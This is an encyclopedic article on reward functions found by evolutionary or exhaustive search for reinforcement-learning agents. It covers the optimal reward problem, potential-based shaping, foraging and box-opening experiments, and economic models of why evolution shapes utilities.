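# Evolved reward functions and drives in artificial life and reinforcement learning

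## Rewards, drives and fitness

An evolved reward function is a rule for rewarding a learning agent, found by evolutionary search rather than written by a person. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its behaviour by trial and error, normally uses a reward that a programmer supplies, such as a point for winning a game or a penalty for a collision. Since the early 1990s, some researchers in reinforcement learning and artificial life (the study of lifelike processes in simulations and robots) have let simulated selection set the reward, partly to get better learners and partly to study how animals evolved hunger, fear and curiosity.

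Some people hold that a machine's goals are always its maker's goals. Evolved rewards seem to be a test case, because nobody specified what the agent pursues, although somebody built the world in which selection took place. It is an open question whether an evolved drive differs in principle from one an engineer specified.

### A learning agent

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, used a simulated forager simple enough to introduce the vocabulary. It lives on a six-by-six grid divided by barriers into four rooms, with food in one corner and water in another. At each time step, the forager can eat, drink, or move one square north, south, east or west. Eating ends its hunger for one step. Drinking ends its thirst, which then has a one in ten chance of returning at each later step. Eating has no effect while the forager is thirsty, so it cannot simply stay beside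 the food.

The forager acts on its state, which consists of its two coordinates, whether it is hungry and whether it is thirsty. Its policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. The reward function turns states or events into numbers, for instance 1 for each step on which the forager is not hungry and 0 for all other steps. The forager learns when an algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the total reward.

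Reward alone is poor guidance, since most squares yield nothing and the forager must cross several of them before it eats. It therefore also needs a value function, a learned estimate of the reward still to come. The forager uses Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table with one estimate, Q(s, a), for each action a in each state s. After every step it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b)]

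The reward is r, s′ is the state that followed, and the last term is the highest estimate among the actions b available in that state. The step size α sets how much each correction changes the estimate. The discount factor γ, 0.99 in this experiment, makes later reward count slightly less than immediate reward.

Suppose every entry starts at zero, α is 0.1, and the forager eats for the first time and receives a reward of 1. The entry for eating on that square rises to 0.1. The next time the forager steps onto the square, the entry for that step rises to 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.01, even though the step earned no reward. Over many visits, the estimates spread backwards from the food across the grid. The forager usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but it occasionally acts at random so that it can find better routes.

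### Evolutionary search and lifetime learning

Q-learning works with any reward function but doesn't provide a way to choose one. Evolutionary search is one way to do so. It begins with a population of candidates that differ (variation). Some leave more copies than others (selection), and the copies resemble their parents (inheritance). Each parent passes on its genotype, which is a description of the candidate. Small random changes to the genotype, called mutations, supply new variation.

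Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, gave each of their simulated prey and predators a genotype of four numbers that set how much reward it gets from eating, moving, seeing prey and seeing predators. A newborn inherits its parent's four numbers, with random noise added, but not its parent's policy. It starts with a randomly initialised neural network and has to learn how to move and feed.

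*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) describes two nested searches on different timescales. The outer search gives a candidate reward function to a fresh agent, places the agent in a randomly drawn environment and lets it learn for a lifetime. A fitness function then scores that lifetime, and the outer search ranks candidates by their average score over many environments. During a lifetime, the reward function stays fixed, and only the value function and the policy change.

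Fitness and reward are easy to confuse because they can measure the same thing, but an agent need never perceive its fitness. The forager's fitness rises by one for every step on which it is not hungry, and water adds nothing to it. A reward function that copies this measure is a fitness-based reward. Another reward function might also penalise thirst. For a learner with limited time or information, the best reward function often differs from fitness.

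Evolution and learning also pick up different regularities. The forager's world always contains food and water, but the corners that hold them change from one lifetime to the next. An inherited reward for being fed is useful in every lifetime. An inherited reward for visiting the north-east corner would help in some lifetimes and mislead in others, so the forager has to learn where the food is. Similarly, Barto (2012) writes in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* that he would expect animals to find a particular place innately rewarding only if it had provided food for generation after generation. Kanagawa and Doya note that no animal can learn from its own death, so they think fear of predators must be innate. An animal might still learn something from a near miss.

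Some simulated worlds have no explicit fitness function. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes environments in which replicators compete endlessly for a limited resource and fitness emerges from their survival and reproduction. Kanagawa and Doya's simulated prey and predators live in a world of this kind. An animal dies if its energy falls below zero, and it also faces a risk of death that depends on its age and energy. Its probability of reproducing rises with its energy. "Fitness" here is a term that an observer applies to the record of births and deaths. The designers still have a large influence through the rules for gaining and using energy.

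### Reward as an internal signal

Textbook diagrams of reinforcement learning show an agent receiving reward from its environment, where a component called the critic computes it. Singh and colleagues divide an animal's environment into an external part, the world around the animal, and an internal part, everything inside the animal except the component that learns from reward. The critic belongs to the internal part, so reward comes from inside the animal rather than from the world around it. Food, for example, is outside, but the signal that rewards eating arises in the nervous system and depends on how full the animal already is.

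For Barto, the learning agent is only one component of an animal or robot, and its "actions" can include releasing a hormone as well as moving a limb. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis add a distinction that psychologists draw between rewards and reward signals. A reward in the ordinary sense is an object, such as a piece of food, but a learning algorithm receives only a signal and works the same way whatever produces it.

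This matters for evolved rewards because a reward function that is part of the body can vary between individuals and pass to their offspring. The learner does not fully control this function. Learning changes what the animal does but does not freely rewrite what counts as reward, so a reward can be internal without being chosen. The division also does not separate curiosity from hunger. A curiosity signal depends on an outside event and on the animal's ability to predict it, just as a food signal depends on the food and on the animal's appetite.

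### Drives and the evidence from exploration

Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019) trace the psychological term "drive" to Robert Woodworth, who took it from mechanics, where a machine's drive is the supply of energy that sets it moving. Woodworth already counted exploration among an organism's native activities.

Clark Hull published the most influential drive theory in the 1940s and early 1950s. As Barto explains it, a bodily deficit or "tissue need" produces a primary drive such as hunger or thirst. The drive energises behaviour, and any behaviour that reduces the drive becomes more likely in future. A neutral stimulus that regularly accompanies the reduction becomes reinforcing itself, which is called secondary reinforcement. In this theory, all motivation comes from bodily needs, either directly or through learning. Hull based the theory on homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps variables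 such as temperature within the range it needs to survive. Designers of artificial agents often borrow the scheme by having a program monitor battery charge or temperature and issue a reward when a deficit shrinks.

Reinforcement learning has counterparts for both halves of the theory. Primary reward is the output of a reward function fixed at birth. Secondary reward comes from the value function, such as the forager's estimate of 0.01 for stepping onto the food square.

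Drives can also affect behaviour without any new learning. In a 1971 experiment by Mollenauer, which Barto describes, hungry rats learned to run down an alley for food. When the experimenter tested some of them without first depriving them of food, they immediately ran more slowly, before they could have learned that the food was now worth less to them. It is therefore useful to define a drive broadly, as any internal state or signal, reward or not, that pushes behaviour towards some outcome.

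Experiments contradicted Hull's claim that all motivation derives from bodily needs. Under some conditions hungry rats explore unfamiliar spaces instead of eating, and rats will cross electrified grids to reach new places. Monkeys press a bar to look out of a window. Harry Harlow's rhesus monkeys worked for hours at mechanical puzzles without food or water in return. Animals with no unmet bodily needs will also work for electrical stimulation of the brain.

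A follower of Hull could answer that exploring had led to food in the past and so had become a secondary reinforcer. Barto gives two reasons why most psychologists rejected this explanation. Children explore very soon after birth, when exploring has had little chance to be paired with food as often as the explanation requires. Secondary reinforcers also lose their power unless the primary reward keeps following them, but the opportunity to explore keeps motivating animals even when no primary reward follows. The better explanation is that evolution built in the motivation to explore, which makes exploration a source of primary reward. These objections don't apply to Hull's account of hunger and thirst.

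Some theorists responded by adding drives for manipulation, exploration and activity. In 1959 Robert White objected that these additions would change the concept of drive beyond recognition. Curiosity corresponds to no tissue need, no final act satisfies it, and an increase in it can be rewarding, as when an animal seeks novelty. White preferred to group such urges together as a motivation towards competence, meaning effective dealings with the environment, and he regarded the homeostatic theories as incomplete rather than wrong. Singh and colleagues reason that if exploration and play became rewarding because they helped ancestors to reproduce, then a search over reward functions for artificial agents should sometimes produce rewards for similar activities.

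### Four meanings of "evolved drive"

The phrase "evolved drive" can refer to four different constructions, and an argument that works for one of them may fail for another.

Selection can act on behaviour directly, without a reward signal. A simulated creature may approach food only because creatures whose controllers made them do so left more descendants. It has no internal number that learning tries to increase, even if an observer would call it hungry. A drive can also be an explicit part of a controller without working through reward. *The value of information and the emergence of communication in evolved e-puck robots* (2026) describes small wheeled robots with an action-selection system modelled on the basal ganglia, brain structures that help to select actions. One parameter sets how strongly hunger pushes the robot to explore. The researchers set it to 0.6, while three evolutionary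 runs arrived at 0.48, −0.19 and 0.13. All three runs weakened the push, and in the run with the negative value, hunger reduced exploration. Because the evolved values differ in sign, they do not establish the right value, but they do allow a comparison of an engineered and an evolved version of the same drive in the same robot.

In other studies people choose the features that can carry reward, and evolution sets a weight for each. The reward in the world of Kanagawa and Doya is a sum of four terms:

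reward = w₁ × items eaten + 0.01 × w₂ × motor effort + 0.1 × w₃ × closeness of nearest prey + 0.1 × w₄ × closeness of nearest predator

Effort and closeness run from 0 to 1. Each animal inherits the weights w₁ to w₄, which start close to zero, so the founders have almost no preferences. If w₄ becomes negative in a prey animal, the sight of a predator is punishing, and the researchers call this fear. If w₄ becomes positive, the animal learns to approach predators. Selection determines the sign and size of each weight, but no animal in this world could evolve a reward for open space, because the formula has no term for it.

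A wider search evolves the reward rule itself, as a program, a formula or a neural network. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021) distinguishes earlier work on predefined features from searches over programs that generate rewards. Its own method mutates the reward at each time step. The survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) covers research that used symbolic regression, a search over mathematical expressions, to find readable reward formulas for simulated robots and Atari video games. It also describes evolved reward networks that transfer to agents not used in training. People have less control over the content of such a reward than over a weighted list of features, though they still supply its inputs and building blocks.

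A fourth route uses gradients. A designer calculates how a small change to each number in the reward function would affect the outer measure of success, then adjusts all the numbers to improve it. There are still two timescales, and again no person writes the final content, but there is no population and nothing reproduces. If an evolved drive is one whose content was set by variation and selection, a reward tuned in this way is not an evolved drive. The outer search of Singh and colleagues is a borderline case. In one experiment they tested 54,000 reward functions from a preset grid of values to find the best, so there was variation and selection, but no candidate descended from any other.

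## Theory: why the best reward is often not fitness itself

A search over reward functions needs a definition of the best one, which Singh and colleagues supplied. Later papers call the task of finding such a reward the optimal reward problem. A counterintuitive consequence of the definition is that an agent rewarded for fitness itself often achieves lower fitness than an agent rewarded for something else.

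### The optimal reward problem

The problem uses these symbols:

- A is the agent, including its learning algorithm, memory, senses and every other setting except its reward function.
- R is the set of reward functions that the search may try, and r is one of them. A(r) is the agent when it learns from r.
- E is an environment, and P is the probability distribution from which each lifetime's environment comes.
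- h is a history, the full record of what an agent observed and did in one lifetime. Chance affects it, so ⟨A(r), E⟩ stands for the distribution of histories that A(r) produces in E.
- F is the fitness function, which turns a whole history into a single number, F(h).

The optimal reward function, r*, is

r* = arg max (r ∈ R) 𝔼[F(h)], where E ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), E⟩

The symbol 𝔼 means the average over everything that varies by chance, and "arg max" picks the r that makes this average highest. The outer search can only estimate this average, from a limited number of lifetimes. The formula does not include the amount of reward the agent collects, so reward matters only through the behaviour it produces.

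J(r) is the average fitness that r produces, and r_F is the fitness-based reward. Singh and colleagues require R to contain r_F. Since r* has the highest J in R, J(r*) cannot be lower than J(r_F). The proof needs no assumptions about how the agent learns or what its world is like, so it cannot be used to determine the size of the gain, which may be zero. Because J is an average, r* may also do worse than r_F in some environments.

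For an agent without limits, the gain is always zero. Such an agent can adopt any policy, including one that depends on everything it has observed, and always adopts the one with the highest expected reward. If its reward is r_F, and it adds up reward the same way F adds up fitness, it already achieves the highest possible expected fitness. A different reward could only move it to a policy that is no better. The agent still has to find out which environment it is in, but it explores as efficiently as possible.

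Sorg, Singh and Lewis conjectured this in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010), and in *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011) Sorg derived it directly from the definitions. Any advantage of r* over r_F must therefore come from the agent's limits.

### A corridor with three cells

A corridor of three cells, small enough to work out by hand, shows how a limit creates the advantage. The cells are numbered 0, 1 and 2. At each time step, the agent either stays or moves forward one cell. When it reaches cell 2, it eats, which adds 1 to its fitness, and immediately returns to cell 0. Each meal takes at least two time steps, so no agent can average more than 1/2 unit of fitness per time step.

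Suppose the agent knows the corridor but looks only one step ahead. It chooses the action with the larger immediate reward, or picks at random if the two are equal. Under the fitness-based reward, it always steps forward from cell 1, because that earns a reward of 1 for eating, while staying earns 0. At cell 0, both actions earn 0, so the agent steps forward only half the time and needs two steps on average to leave. Each meal therefore takes three steps on average, so the agent earns 1/3 per step.

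The reward can also include a bonus b for every step that ends on cell 1. If b is between 0 and 1, the agent leaves cell 0 at once to collect b, then leaves cell 1 at once because eating gives more reward than b. Its fitness averages 1/2 per step, the maximum, although standing on cell 1 still adds no fitness.

If b is greater than 1, the agent gets more reward from staying on cell 1 than from eating, so it stays there forever and has a fitness of 0. Even a far-sighted agent would do the same, because staying gives b per step, while going round the circuit gives (1 + b)/2 per step, which is less whenever b exceeds 1.

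An agent that plans two steps ahead can see the food from cell 0, so it doesn't need a bonus if it slightly discounts the future. Without discounting, an agent on cell 1 is indifferent between eating now and eating one step later, since both meals fall within its two-step view. It would choose at random and fall back to 1/3. With a discount factor of 0.99, the later meal is worth only 0.99, so the agent eats immediately and earns 1/2. Only the short-sighted agent benefits from the bonus, even though both agents have the same corridor and fitness function.

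### Rewards that offset an agent's limits

Sorg and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger world. Their agent lived on a three-by-three grid of dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. Whenever the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of another corridor. The agent could see the worm, learned how its own moves worked, and planned a fixed number of steps ahead. From the worst position, it had to look eight steps ahead to foresee a meal. The reward combined a term for eating with a term for taking actions the agent had not recently taken in its current situation. The researchers searched for the best weights separately for each planning depth from 0 to 9.

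At depth 0 the agent moved randomly regardless of its reward, and at depth 8 or more the fitness-based reward was already optimal. At the depths in between, the best reward did much better than the fitness-based one, sometimes improving performance as much as two extra steps of planning would. When the agent couldn't foresee a meal, the bonus gave it a reason to search the corridors systematically. Similarly, in the three-cell corridor, an agent with no look-ahead earns 1/4 under any reward, an agent with one step of look-ahead gains from a bonus, and a discounting agent with two steps does not.

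Agents can have limits other than short-sightedness. In another of their worlds, a dark room covers two adjacent squares that the agent's location sensor cannot tell apart. The agent learns a model in which its next location depends only on its current sensor reading and action. Under the fitness-based reward, it repeatedly enters the room and leaves on the same side, because its model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other side. It eats about 14 times per 1,000 steps.

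Sorg and colleagues gave this agent a reward with weighted terms for eating, for trying unfamiliar actions, and for being in places where its model had recently made errors. The search assigned the model-error term a large negative weight. The agent then took the long way round the room and ate about 90 times per 1,000 steps, almost as often as the best agent that avoids the room.

In the next world, a giant fan blew the agent away from the food. The agent ate about 34 meals per 1,000 steps with the fitness-based reward, 81 with the best reward for this world, and 78 with the reward that the search had found for the dark room. That reward worked in both worlds because it compensated for the agent's model, which was inaccurate in both.

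The researchers designed these worlds to expose particular limits and chose reward terms they expected to help, so the search set only the weights. The results therefore show that helpful rewards exist, but not how often an unguided search would find them. Another experiment used an existing task, in which a two-jointed arm must swing its tip above a line. Rewarding the height of the tip helped a Q-learning agent at all but the coarsest setting of its value estimates.

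### Evaluation and guidance

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a single reward function both scores the agent's behaviour and steers it. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) calls these two roles evaluation and guidance. The optimal reward problem separates them, using F for evaluation and r for guidance. Bratman, Sorg and their colleagues mostly write about human designers, for whom F measures what the designer wants, but the mathematics is the same when F is biological fitness.

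An experiment by Sorg shows how much the best reward can differ from fitness. On a six-by-six grid, one corner has an endless supply of worms and another has an endless supply of fish. Eating a worm adds 0.04 to the agent's fitness and eating a fish adds 1, but the agent can catch a fish only if it has carried a worm across the grid without eating it. Sorg gave a Q-learning agent lifespans from 1,000 to 50,000 steps. For each lifespan, he searched for the best rewards for eating worms and eating fish.

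For lifespans of up to about 12,000 steps, the agent cannot learn to fish in time, and the best reward slightly favours worms. Between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, it could learn to fish but would have too little time left to benefit. The best reward then strongly favours worms and punishes eating fish, which reverses the order of the scores. From 26,000 steps onwards, the best reward favours fish and punishes eating worms, so that the agent does not eat its bait on the way to the fish.

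Sorg also tested rewards that added the same constant to the reward for every outcome, which kept the designer's order of preference. Even with the best of these, the agent fished only when its lifespan was at least about 40,000 steps. The best reward also depended on how often the agent acted randomly. An agent that acts randomly more often eats its bait by accident more often, so fishing becomes worthwhile only in a longer life.

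Searching for a better reward takes computation, which the formula for r* ignores. Bratman and colleagues therefore distinguish weak from strong mitigation of an agent's limits. Weak mitigation means that some reward in R gives higher fitness than the fitness-based reward, regardless of how much computation it took to find. Strong mitigation means that, with a fixed amount of computation, an agent that uses part of it to search for a better reward outperforms one that uses all of it for planning.

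They demonstrated strong mitigation with a two-part agent in which one part adjusts the reward during the agent's life and the other plans with it. In a small foraging world, the two-part agent did better when it had less than about 0.22 milliseconds for each decision. With more time, planning deeper with the fitness-based reward worked better. The two-part agent also won more often at the board game Othello for the same thinking time, using a gradient method to adjust its reward. It did badly in a taxi-driving task when it had to learn a model of the world at the same time, possibly because the planning part kept changing while the other part was trying to learn about it.

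Weak mitigation can still be enough when the search for a reward function happens outside the individual's lifetime. Bratman and colleagues note that a search requiring a lot of computation can be worthwhile if its result is used for a long time. Inherited reward functions fit this case, since many generations can use what earlier generations tested.

### What potential-based shaping can and cannot do

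Engineers already had a safe way of adding helpful rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which additions leave an agent's best policy unchanged. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential. For every move from state s to state s′, add the shaping reward

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Under standard conditions, any policy that is optimal with the shaping reward is also optimal without it. Along any path, the potential of each state the agent passes through enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and these terms cancel. Over a long life only the potential of the starting state remains, and the agent cannot change that. Going round in circles therefore earns nothing extra. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Apart from rescaling the whole reward, any change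 that lacks this form can make a bad policy look best, unless one knows more about the environment.

The corridor bonus does not have this form, because the agent collects b again each time it stays on cell 1. But a potential would work just as well for the short-sighted agent, which looks only one step ahead. If cell 1 has a potential of c and cell 0 has a potential of 0, stepping onto cell 1 gives a reward of γc, staying there gives −(1 − γ)c per step, and eating gives 1 − c. The agent goes straight to the food and earns 1/2 whenever c lies between 0 and 1/γ. If c is larger, the agent still loiters, because the theorem guarantees only that the optimal policy stays the same, and this agent cannot compute that policy.

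Sorg proved a general version of this. For an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead, shaping has the same effect as adding a score to the last state in each path it considers, much as chess programs score the positions at the end of their look-ahead. If the score equals the true value of that state, it exactly accounts for the rewards beyond the look-ahead. Shaping can therefore fully compensate for a short look-ahead if that is the agent's only limit.

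Potential-based shaping cannot fix the behavior of an agent whose model of the world is wrong. The agent in the dark-room world already plans far enough ahead, but it plans with a wrong model. The theorem also applies to the world as the agent models it, so no potential defined on what the agent observes can change which plan looks best to it. Singh and colleagues make a similar argument about a forager that cannot see its food from a distance. To explore persistently, the forager needs a reward that changes its best policy, and shaping is designed to leave that policy unchanged.

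The effect of shaping also fades as an agent learns. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that, for a Q-learning agent, a shaping reward has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to the starting entries in its table of estimates. Experience gradually overwrites those entries. Shaping therefore gives the agent a useful head start, but Singh and colleagues point out that it may not last long enough when a behaviour brings benefits only late in life, such as opening boxes that stay empty for the first half of the agent's lifetime.

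Agents that plan by sampling possible futures face a further difficulty. Random errors enter at every step of the sampled paths, but potential-based shaping can correct only the value at the end. Sorg compared shaping with unrestricted rewards in small mazes with pits that sent the agent back to the start, and the unrestricted rewards did better at every planning depth he tested. Their larger number of adjustable parameters could have explained the difference. In Othello, however, Sorg gave both kinds of reward the same 64 board features, and the unrestricted kind still did better.

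### Why evolution would make people want food and sex

Economists reached a similar conclusion by asking why people also want food and sex for their own sake when descendants are what count in evolution. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, treat evolution as a designer that chooses a utility function (a numerical measure of what someone wants) for an agent with imperfect beliefs.

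Their agent makes a single decision, such as whether to take an opportunity to eat. It succeeds if it survives long enough to reproduce, which has probability p if it accepts the opportunity and q if it rejects it. The agent receives a noisy signal about each probability and uses one fixed rule to turn both signals into estimates. Let Δ be the true difference, p − q, and let δ be the agent's estimate of it. Success gives a utility of 1 and accepting gives a utility of y, so the agent accepts if y + δ is above zero. If y is zero, its utility depends only on success.

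Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the fitness-maximising y satisfies

𝔼[Δ | δ = −y] = 0

The left-hand side is the average true difference in the cases where the agent is undecided. If accepting is actually better in those cases, a slightly higher y turns some mistaken refusals into correct acceptances, so y should rise until the two options are equally good when the agent is undecided. A y of zero is best only if the options are equally good, on average, whenever the agent believes they are.

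In one of their examples, p is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and the agent observes it exactly. The true q is always 1/3, but the agent's signal about q is uniform noise between 0 and 1. If the agent treats both signals as accurate, the average of Δ when δ = t is 1/6 + t/2. This is zero at t = −1/3, so the best y is 1/3. These probabilities give a success rate of 50% for an agent that cares only about success and about 52.5% for one that also likes accepting by this amount. A perfectly informed agent would reach 55.6%.

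The best utility for an act corrects for the errors the agent makes when it is nearly undecided, and does not measure how valuable the act is. An agent that fully understands an act's consequences needs no separate liking for it, however important the act may be. Even when the agent's estimates for both options are correct on average, evolution can do best by making one of them slightly unattractive.

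Samuelson and Swinkels explain why evolution would shape an agent's utility instead of just improving its beliefs. They argue that selection can easily make people like carrots a little more or less, but that inborn knowledge of vitamin A and everything it does in the body would be far harder to evolve. They also show that, if one rule must handle every kind of signal, even the best rule usually leaves errors for utility to correct.

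These errors can differ between situations, which is how the model explains temptation. Hunters may have good information about whether a hunt is dangerous but poor information about whether they can safely skip a meal. It can then help if going without a steak feels worse when the steak is in front of them, because they will eat available food but can still call off a bad hunt. Samuelson and Swinkels see the resulting inner conflict as useful rather than as an evolutionary mistake.

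Arthur Robson gave a different reason in 2001, which Samuelson and Swinkels summarise. His agents must learn from experience which foods are best where they live. An agent that judged foods only by its number of descendants would have far too few cases to learn from, whereas a liking for certain nutrients gives feedback at every meal. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, an SFU seminar abstract, explains the desire for food by the same division between inherited and learned knowledge that Singh and colleagues describe.

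Psychologists report that people choose according to "decision utilities" that routinely overestimate how much they will enjoy the results. In *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, Robson and Samuelson (2011) argue that this gap between decision and experienced utility may also solve an evolutionary design problem.

These are all models of what selection would favour under stated assumptions. They explain how a desire for food could increase fitness more than a desire for descendants alone, but they do not show that human desires arose this way.

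### When the assumptions fail

The formula for r* assumes that the fitness function stays the same whatever other agents do. Samuelson and Swinkels could treat evolution as maximisation because, in their model, an agent's success does not depend on how common other types are. Where animals compete for food or hunt one another, the best reward for one animal depends on the rewards the others inherited, so it can change whenever the population does. Such a population may settle where no mutant does better, but average fitness is not necessarily at its highest there.

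The formula also assumes that the distribution of environments stays fixed. In the fish and worm experiment, lengthening the agent's life from 25,000 to 26,000 steps reversed the best reward. An agent with the reward that was best for the shorter life would keep eating worms even if it lived long enough for fishing to be the better choice. The dark-room reward, by contrast, kept most of its benefit in the windy world. A reward that compensates for a weakness in the agent is more likely to work in other environments, because the agent still has that weakness there.

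Finally, the guarantee that r* is at least as good as r_F assumes that the search finds r*. Singh and colleagues do not claim to find the true optimum, and their argument requires only rewards that improve on others. But an imperfect search can return a reward worse than r_F, particularly if it evaluates each candidate on only a few lifetimes, where luck can distort the result. The guarantee also fails if R does not contain r_F. For example, the reward formula for Kanagawa and Doya's prey and predators has no term for producing offspring.

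Samuelson and Swinkels assume a landscape with a single peak, which evolution can climb by small mutations. The corridor has a plateau instead. Fitness per step is 1/3 if b is exactly 0, 1/2 if b is between 0 and 1, and 0 if b is negative or above 1. Starting from b = 0, any small increase raises fitness. After that, a bonus of 0.1 is as fit as one of 0.9, so mutations can carry b back and forth until some descendants pass 1 and starve. Two equally successful populations could therefore evolve very different bonuses, and the exact size of an evolved weight may have no significance.

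## Search experiments on single learning agents

Experimenters have run the outer search on simulated learners to find out what an optimal reward looks like and how much an ordinary learner gains from it, since the definition of an optimal reward specifies neither.

### A reward for opening boxes

Singh and colleagues used the same six-by-six grid as for the hungry and thirsty forager, but replaced the food and water with two boxes in two of the four corners. This gives six possible layouts, and the boxes stay in place for the agent's whole life. The agent can move, open a box or eat. A closed box always contains prey. When the agent opens a box, it is half-open for one step, and the agent can eat the prey only during that step. The box then opens fully and the prey escapes. An open box has a one in ten chance of closing at each step. Each meal adds 1 to the agent's fitness and ends its hunger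 for one step.

The agent learned by Q-learning. The candidate reward functions ignored its location and assigned a number between −1 and 1 to each of the seven possible combinations of hunger and box status. The researchers used their earlier experience with this world to choose a limited set of values for each combination, and tested 54,000 reward functions. For each function, they tried several learning rates and rates of random action and kept the best result, so that a function would not score poorly just because the learner's settings didn't suit it. They averaged the reported results over 200 randomly drawn environments.

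They ran the search under two conditions. In the constant condition, the agent lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always held food. In the step condition, it lived for 20,000 steps, but the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000. Nothing the agent did in the first half of its life could raise its fitness directly, so this half served as an extreme version of childhood. The search found these rewards:

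| State of the agent and boxes | Best reward, constant condition | Best reward, step condition |
|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
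| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

A box is half-open only just after the agent has opened it, so the two half-open rows reward the agent for opening boxes. In the step condition this reward is negative, but less so than the −0.05 the agent gets in the other hungry states, which is enough to make opening attractive. The agent spent the first 10,000 steps, when there was no food, playing with the boxes and learning the way to them. When food appeared, it began eating at almost its full rate. An agent with the best fitness-based reward still had to discover that opening boxes leads to food, and its rate of eating rose only gradually.

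The size of the advantage depends on which fitness-based reward is used for comparison. Singh and colleagues allowed these rewards two values, one for having just eaten and one for being hungry, which covered every other state. The best of them gave hunger a small negative value. Because Q-learning table entries start near zero, a penalty on every hungry step makes the actions the agent has tried look worse than untried ones, so it explores. Agents whose reward for hunger was exactly 0 lacked this push and did much worse. A small constant penalty therefore produced some of the exploration that one might otherwise credit to a more elaborate reward.

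Picking the highest of 54,000 noisy averages also tends to overestimate the winner's fitness. Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, partly checked this by retesting the winning reward on 30 sampled environments with a different learning algorithm. Its total fitness was 13,374, compared with 11,847 for a simple hand-written reward based on fitness, a gain of about 13%.

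Dabney and Barto also disputed the finding that running between the two boxes is better than waiting beside one in most layouts. The best reward is higher for a meal when the other box is open too, and Singh and colleagues' agent learned to run back and forth, while the agent with the fitness-based reward mostly waited. Singh and colleagues favoured running because the average trip takes fewer than ten steps and an open box takes ten on average to close. Dabney and Barto calculated a probability of 0.684 that a box closes before the agent could reach the other one, and concluded that waiting is optimal. Their formula gives about 0.57 for the distances they list, and neither probability shows which habit is better, because fitness depends on meals per step. If moves never fail, an agent that waits eats once every 12 steps. With the same distances, an agent that runs eats once every 9 to 11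 steps in three of the six layouts, and once every 13 to 17 steps in the other three. The better habit depends on the layout, which the agent has to learn, but the inherited reward encourages running in all of them.

### A reward for doing something different

Singh and colleagues' foraging experiment used a three-by-three grid of dead-end corridors like the one in Sorg's planning experiment, except that the agent could not see the worm until it stood on the same square. The agent built a model of the world from the recorded results of its moves, and at every step took the action that was best according to that model. The model described the world only by the agent's location, its hunger and whether there was a worm on its square. This left out where the agent had last eaten, which mattered because a new worm never appeared there.

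With a fitness-based reward, the mistake keeps the agent returning to an empty square. At first the model predicts no reward anywhere, so the agent moves at random until it finds a worm. After it eats, the next worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. But the model has recorded food on only one square, so it predicts that going back there will sometimes produce another worm. The agent goes back, finds nothing, lowers its estimate slightly and tries again, because the model still predicts a small chance of food there and none elsewhere. No worm can appear on that square until the agent eats the one in the other corridor, which it has no reason to visit.

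The researchers searched over rewards with two terms, one for eating and one for taking actions that the agent had not taken recently:

reward = β₁ × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. The second term is 0 for an action it took there one step ago, 0.9 after ten steps and 0.99 after a hundred. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change the agent's behaviour, so only their signs and ratio matter.

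The best weights were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for actions not taken recently. Over lifetimes of 10,000 steps, agents with this reward ate an average of 408.7 worms. Agents with the fitness-based reward ate 1.09, and agents that acted at random ate 60.5. With the best reward, the agent's model still predicted food in the wrong places. But the longer the agent stayed out of a corridor, the more it valued the untried moves there, until their value outweighed that of the wrongly predicted food. The agent then searched the corridors one after another. Without some reward for eating, it would have eaten only by accident while trying out actions.

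The best reward produced about 376 times as much fitness as the fitness-based reward, but this ratio mostly reflects how badly the fitness-based agent failed. Even random actions produced 56 times as much fitness as that agent. The best reward produced almost seven times as much as random behaviour, which is a better measure of what systematic exploration added. Unlike the Q-learning agents in the boxes world, the fitness-based agent never took a random action once its model preferred something. A few random moves would probably also have helped it escape this failure, though less efficiently.

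### From exhaustive search to evolution

Singh and colleagues describe their searches in both experiments as approximately exhaustive, although in the foraging experiment they sampled ratios of the two weights more finely where the results warranted it. Neither experiment used evolution, despite the paper's subtitle, "An Evolutionary Perspective".

An exhaustive search has the advantage of covering the whole range of rewards. For the hungry and thirsty forager, Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, even though drinking adds nothing to fitness. The best penalty was 0.04, and only a narrow range around it helped. Some other rewards kept the forager free of thirst for much longer, but it then spent too little time eating. Good rewards occupy a small region of the range, but the search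 did not test whether a population could reach that region by mutation and selection.

Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, searched for reward functions with genetic programming, which evolves small computer programs by altering and recombining the better ones. Each program received facts about the forager's state and returned a reward. The fitness function was unchanged.

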